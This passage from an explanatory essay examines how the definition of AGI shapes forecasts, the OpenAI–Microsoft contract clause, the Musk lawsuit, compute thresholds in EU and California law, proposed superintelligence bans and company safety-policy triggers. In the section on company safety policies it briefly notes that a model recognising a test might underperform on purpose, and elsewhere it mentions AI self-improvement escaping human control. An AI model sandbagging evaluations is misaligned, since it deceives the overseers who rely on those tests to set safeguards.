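Only the first change makes the milestone harder to reach, and it delays the date by about four months. The last two concern what AI does now, and they put the date anywhere from 2027 to 2030. Both figures have some basis. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold gain in speed. A study by METR found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Measuring what AI does now more accurately would narrow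 the range of dates for this milestone more than improving the definition would.

Some of the disagreement is harder to trace. One of the forecasters, writing for the AI Futures Project, guessed that the biggest remaining difference with Kokotajlo over the Automated Coder was one of "vibes". Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in coding would lead to it in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while the other forecaster felt that it would take longer.

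Precise wording doesn't remove this kind of disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent, though the definition was hardly in dispute. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt made Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precise enough to turn out true or false and gave it about a 6 per cent chance, though Anthropic might not accept his version.

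When people share a definition, new evidence can bring their forecasts closer together. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027. Lifland still expected the Automated Coder in 2030. Three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, both thought the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

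## How do contracts, laws and safety policies depend on the definition?

The definition of AGI can matter more in a contract than in a forecast, because it can decide who gets billions of dollars. Contracts, laws and company policies often rely on a trigger, an observable condition that sets off a duty, right or restriction. One famous contract used AGI as a trigger, but most laws and safety policies use something easier to define, such as the computing power used to train a model or the model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

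A trigger's condition should be observable and hard to game. The trigger should also fire before the harm occurs, and a false alarm should cost little. Triggers that fire earlier tend to produce more false alarms because they rely on weaker evidence. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* is worth taking if the probability of the harm is above *C*/*H*. For example, a reporting rule that costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage is worth having if the chance of that damage is above one in a thousand. A pause in development that costs $100 billion would not be worth it to prevent the same damage, even if the damage were certain.

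### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights would stop at AGI. The contract stayed secret until a trial in 2026. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it adopts the test in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. When OpenAI announced the investment, it described AGI differently, as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A system that did most ordinary jobs slightly better than the people who now do them could meet the contract's definition but not the one in the announcement.

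Neither wording specifies who decides whether a system is AGI. OpenAI gave that decision to its nonprofit board, which had six members when VentureBeat reported on the arrangement. Anything the board judged to be AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences.

The companies later agreed on a financial test. According to a December 2024 report cited by Willison, they agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, which is roughly what Apple earns in a year. Profits are easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but the reported test depends on the *ability* to generate them, which has to be forecast. Fletcher and Khan also ask in *Pathways to AGI* how an AI would "generate" a profit, and whether it would have to create new economic value itself. The test is also a poor guide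 to intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a merely useful product. A system that could do nearly all human work might earn much less if competitors had one too.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). That month, Microsoft (2025) announced an agreement that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that no longer mentioned AGI.

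| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights are exclusive | Until AGI | No longer |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

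The panel made the trigger harder to manipulate, but it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI and would still have had to decide what "most" work meant. Verified AGI would have freed OpenAI from sharing its revenue and from Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI had a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft to dispute the declaration. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold changes both companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same. They think it may reward delay, vagueness about what a system can do, and shifting definitions.

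In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. The April terms then made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force. The new terms use dates instead, which everyone can observe and neither company can bring forward by making a claim about its software. Dates don't depend on what AI can do, but that hardly matters in an agreement about dividing revenue.

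The change also lowered the stakes of talking about AGI. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he thought GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, his statement did not stop any payments or lead a panel to meet. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing, where someone asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

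### AGI in court

A lawsuit in early 2024 could have required a court to decide what AGI is. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, saying it had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. According to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*, he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", which would have put the model outside Microsoft's licence. His evidence included GPT-4's scores on a bar exam (90th percentile) and on a verbal reasoning test for graduate applicants (99th percentile), as well as a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI.

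As Freethink noted, exam results were weak evidence that a model met a definition of AGI based on work. Musk was more convincing when he argued in his complaint that OpenAI's new board lacked the expertise to judge independently whether the company had reached AGI. According to Fletcher and Khan, a later filing extended the AGI claim to GPT-4T and GPT-4o.

AGI played a minor part when the case came to trial in April 2026. Musk testified that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm, with capped profits, that would close once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". She barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks, because the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust (The Information, *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*). After three weeks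 of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The verdict therefore did not settle the merits of his complaint or whether GPT-4 was AGI.

Courts have many earlier cases to guide them when they interpret vague terms such as "reasonable care", but a jury interpreting "AGI" would have had to choose among rival definitions, each with its own expert witness. Courts are also slow. More than three years passed between GPT-4's release and the verdict, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model several times. A ruling that late can't prevent a harm, though it can settle who owes money.

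### Laws that count computing power

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models instead of AGI. It defines them, without comparing them to people, as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition leaves "significant" open to interpretation. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested counting a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech would not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

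The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. It imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it, and must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a smaller model that seems dangerous.

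Training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion adjustable values on 15 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold for systemic risk.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts any computing power used to train the same model further. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will contribute to more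 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological or chemical weapon, so the law does refer to human expertise, but only for a narrow kind of work.

Developers can easily tell when a training run will cross a computing threshold. Because they plan runs in advance, the threshold applies before anyone can misuse the finished model. A false alarm means some extra paperwork and testing. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. A company can improve a model's abilities without a much bigger training run by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model reason for longer when people use it. Training methods also get more efficient. If the same ability takes a third as much computing power each year, what needs 10²⁶ operations today will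 need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Both laws provide for updates, but these will prevent the problem only if they are made in time.

A rule can also take effect too late because of the event that triggers it. The AI Act's definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market, and Constantin notes that the Commission's power to evaluate models begins only once they are on the market. That is a serious gap if the greatest risks come from a company using its most capable model internally, for instance to build the next one. In the United States, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, set up voluntary access to advanced models before release. Brockman told reporters that the government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes,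 but Constantin points out that the framework expressly does not provide clearance.

The American defence act for 2026 uses the term AGI. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee to study how advanced AI, including AGI, may develop and how the armed forces should adopt and govern it, and to report to Congress early in 2027. Vagueness does little harm here because the duties depend on dates. Too broad a view of AGI would waste some staff time, and Congress can ask for another report if the committee's view is too narrow.

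### Calling everything "Super Intelligence"

A government can also change a term without changing any rule. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order covers official communications and non-statutory documents, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, which creates a problem for organisations that have to match their own rules to the government's. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology companies signed a separate SI accord at about the same time.

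Trump prefers the term because, as he put it in December, "It's not artificial, it's super", but the label covers far more than the word usually means. Federal law defines AI as, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Trump's own order on AI from January 2025, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces, adopted that definition. It covers even a spam filter, so an agency that follows the new order would have to call its spam filter a form of Super Intelligence.

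The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That period ended on 28 November. A week later some agencies were still using "AI", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, contrasted the official usage with the ordinary one. The order creates no new duty for AI developers, so it isn't currently a trigger. But if Congress or a regulator later wrote a rule for "superintelligence", the courts might have to decide whether it covered a few future systems or nearly all software that makes predictions.

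### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the signatories.

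This definition describes clearly enough what the signatories fear, but a ban based on it would take effect too late. Nobody can show that a system outperforms all humans until the system exists, and by then the ban has failed. A developer could also easily evade the ban by leaving its system bad at a few tasks and saying that it doesn't outperform people at "essentially all" of them. A workable ban therefore needs a condition that inspectors can check earlier.

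The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, proposed a limit on training compute in a draft treaty of November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under supervision. Inspectors could enforce this by tracking AI chips, and the limit leaves a wide margin for error. But false alarms would be very damaging. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the treaty would have banned training a 2023 model that was plainly not superintelligent. Whether this is reasonable depends on *C*/*H*. People who think the harm is human extinction will give up a great deal to prevent even a small chance of it, but the treaty will look like a ban on useful medicine and software to anyone who considers extinction far-fetched.

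Some definitions of superintelligence are also becoming less demanding. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to government tests before deployment. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most kinds of task, and perhaps alter themselves in ways that escape human control. Apart from that last condition, this is close to what most people mean by AGI. A ban using the bill's definition could apply many years earlier than one using the institute's, though both would be bans on superintelligence.

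A policy could restrict a process instead of a level of ability. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Giella), in which AI systems build better successors. A limit on this process would apply before superintelligence existed. But outsiders would find the process hard to observe, and it is unclear where it begins, since AI already helps with research at companies where people still direct the work.

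### Triggers in company safety policies

Most triggers in the main AI companies' safety policies are specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level in biology if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a "high" model, and while it is developing a "critical" one.

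Constantin reports that OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Both versions of the model therefore block the most advanced cyber abilities, and the one planned for paying ChatGPT users has extra protections. Brockman said on the same day that the model was AGI, but that judgement did not trigger any restrictions.

Dangerous abilities are easier to test than general intelligence, since testers can check whether a model finds a flaw in a piece of software or helps novices with a laboratory task. But a developer that wants to avoid a restriction can test half-heartedly, and a model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose. Some abilities, such as helping to start an epidemic, are also unsafe to test in full, so testers use substitute tasks, and people can disagree about how much the results show.

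Companies can allow for this uncertainty by applying protections before they are sure a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping to make weapons, though it had not established this. If the model was below the threshold, the result was unneeded security and some refusals to answer harmless questions about biology, which are minor compared with the harm of helping someone make weapons.

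Anthropic went further with a different threshold, for AI-accelerated progress. Under the 2025 version of its policy, a model would reach this threshold if it compressed two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The acceleration could be observed or projected. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

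A trigger based on expectations will fire earlier than one that requires proof, which helps if progress is speeding up, but outsiders can't observe an expectation. METR's estimate of a doubled pace, published five days before, gives the claim some independent support, though Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. It is also unclear whether a company would be tempted to overstate or understate its forecast, since fast progress may attract both investors, who are the audience for a securities filing, and regulators. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company then has to do. If the forecast turned out to be wrong, better security would still be worth having, but a long pause would not. The company also wrote the policy itself and has revised it several times, so the duties bind it only as far as it is willing to keep them.

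In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggests that a typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so the promise depends on a forecast as well as on the definition of AGI. OpenAI would have to judge a rival's values, caution and chances, and decide what counts as AGI, while having a strong commercial interest in finding that the promise did not apply. The promise may still mean something as a statement of intent, but it is a very weak trigger.

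### One system under every rule

Suppose a company trains a system using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The system matches experts in biology and software, but loses track of office work that lasts more than a few hours, such as organising a conference or closing a company's accounts. The table shows how each trigger would apply.

| Trigger | Does it fire? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in the 2019 OpenAI–Microsoft contract | No | Too much valuable work consists of long office tasks |
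| The reported $100 billion profit test | Possibly | Help with software might sell well enough |
| EU general-purpose model | Yes | It does many different tasks |
| EU systemic risk | Yes | Its training exceeded 10²⁵ operations |
| California's SB 53 | No | Its training stayed below 10²⁶ operations |
| Future of Life Institute's prohibition | No | People still outperform it at some tasks |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty | Yes | Its training exceeded 10²⁴ operations |
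| OpenAI's "high" level in biology | Probably | It might help novices make a weapon, but expertise in theory doesn't guarantee this |
| Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress | Possibly | It could speed up AI research, which is largely software work |

This system can give expert help with a weapon, a danger that California's law lists, but the law doesn't cover it because its training used half the required computing power. If the company had trained it for twice as long, the law would apply even if the extra training had made the system no more dangerous.

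The contract and the prohibition miss the danger for a different reason. They require breadth, so a system that could help a terrorist may fall outside them because it is poor at office work. A system's danger depends mostly on its strongest abilities, while most definitions of AGI depend on its average or weakest ones. When abilities are uneven, a system can become dangerous years before it meets such a definition.

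The opposite system, which is reliable at office work but knows little biology or software, would pass every safety test in the table for dangerous abilities, but it could put millions of people out of work. A government deciding when to expand unemployment insurance would learn much more from a measure of breadth, or from the number of people losing their jobs.

For this reason Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each kind of action to its own evidence. They would tie safety measures to what AI can do and whether it changes an existing risk, for example by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. The trigger for these measures belongs in the first of their three stages (capability, deployment and social change). Help for workers can wait for a later stage, when effects on jobs and productivity have been observed, because unemployment builds up over months and a government can respond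 as it happens.

They also suggest concrete signs that planners should revise their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or automating more than half of AI research. The software sign is easy to check, and the imagined system might well meet it. The research sign is harder to check, because "half" could refer to tasks, hours or costs, and only the companies have the data. Sarma and colleagues expect competing companies to hesitate to share such figures, and suggest that governments could arrange joint sharing.

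### Should policy refer to AGI at all?

If other triggers work better, policymakers might drop AGI altogether. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) makes the fullest case against AGI as a goal. The paper is mainly about research, but most of its argument also applies to policy. It argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement, since people can all endorse "AGI" while wanting different things. The term also encourages bad science, because nobody can test progress towards a goal with no fixed meaning, and it makes choices about values, such as which human abilities are worth automating, look technical. The paper adds that pursuing generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, and that commercial incentives and luck can decide which goals win, while the people AI affects have little say. It recommends that researchers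 pursue specific and more varied goals, and that more people help choose them.

The history of the Microsoft clause supports their point about agreement. Two well-advised companies signed a contract that used the term "AGI", spent years changing how they would decide what it meant, and finally took it out. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AGI is not a milestone also supports the point, since a trigger needs an event that people can recognise when it happens.

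But a list of specific dangers covers only those that someone thought of in advance. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model mainly because it feared a flood of fake text. A safety policy based on that year's worries might not have mentioned biology. Systems with broad abilities are the most likely to do something nobody listed, and a term for broad ability reminds planners to prepare for that. The European test of "significant generality" partly meets this need without mentioning human level, by placing basic duties on a wide class of models before anyone has shown that a particular one is dangerous.

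A shared word also helps people discuss plans before they agree on details. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a military contingency, such as a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is or exactly how it would begin. A committee can study AGI on that basis, and a president and a voter can argue about whether they want it. These discussions don't require a precise boundary, because nobody gains or loses a right when a system crosses it. But a legislator who wants to attach a fine or a ban to AGI needs at least a list of tasks, a group of people to compare the system with, and someone other than its developer to make the comparison.
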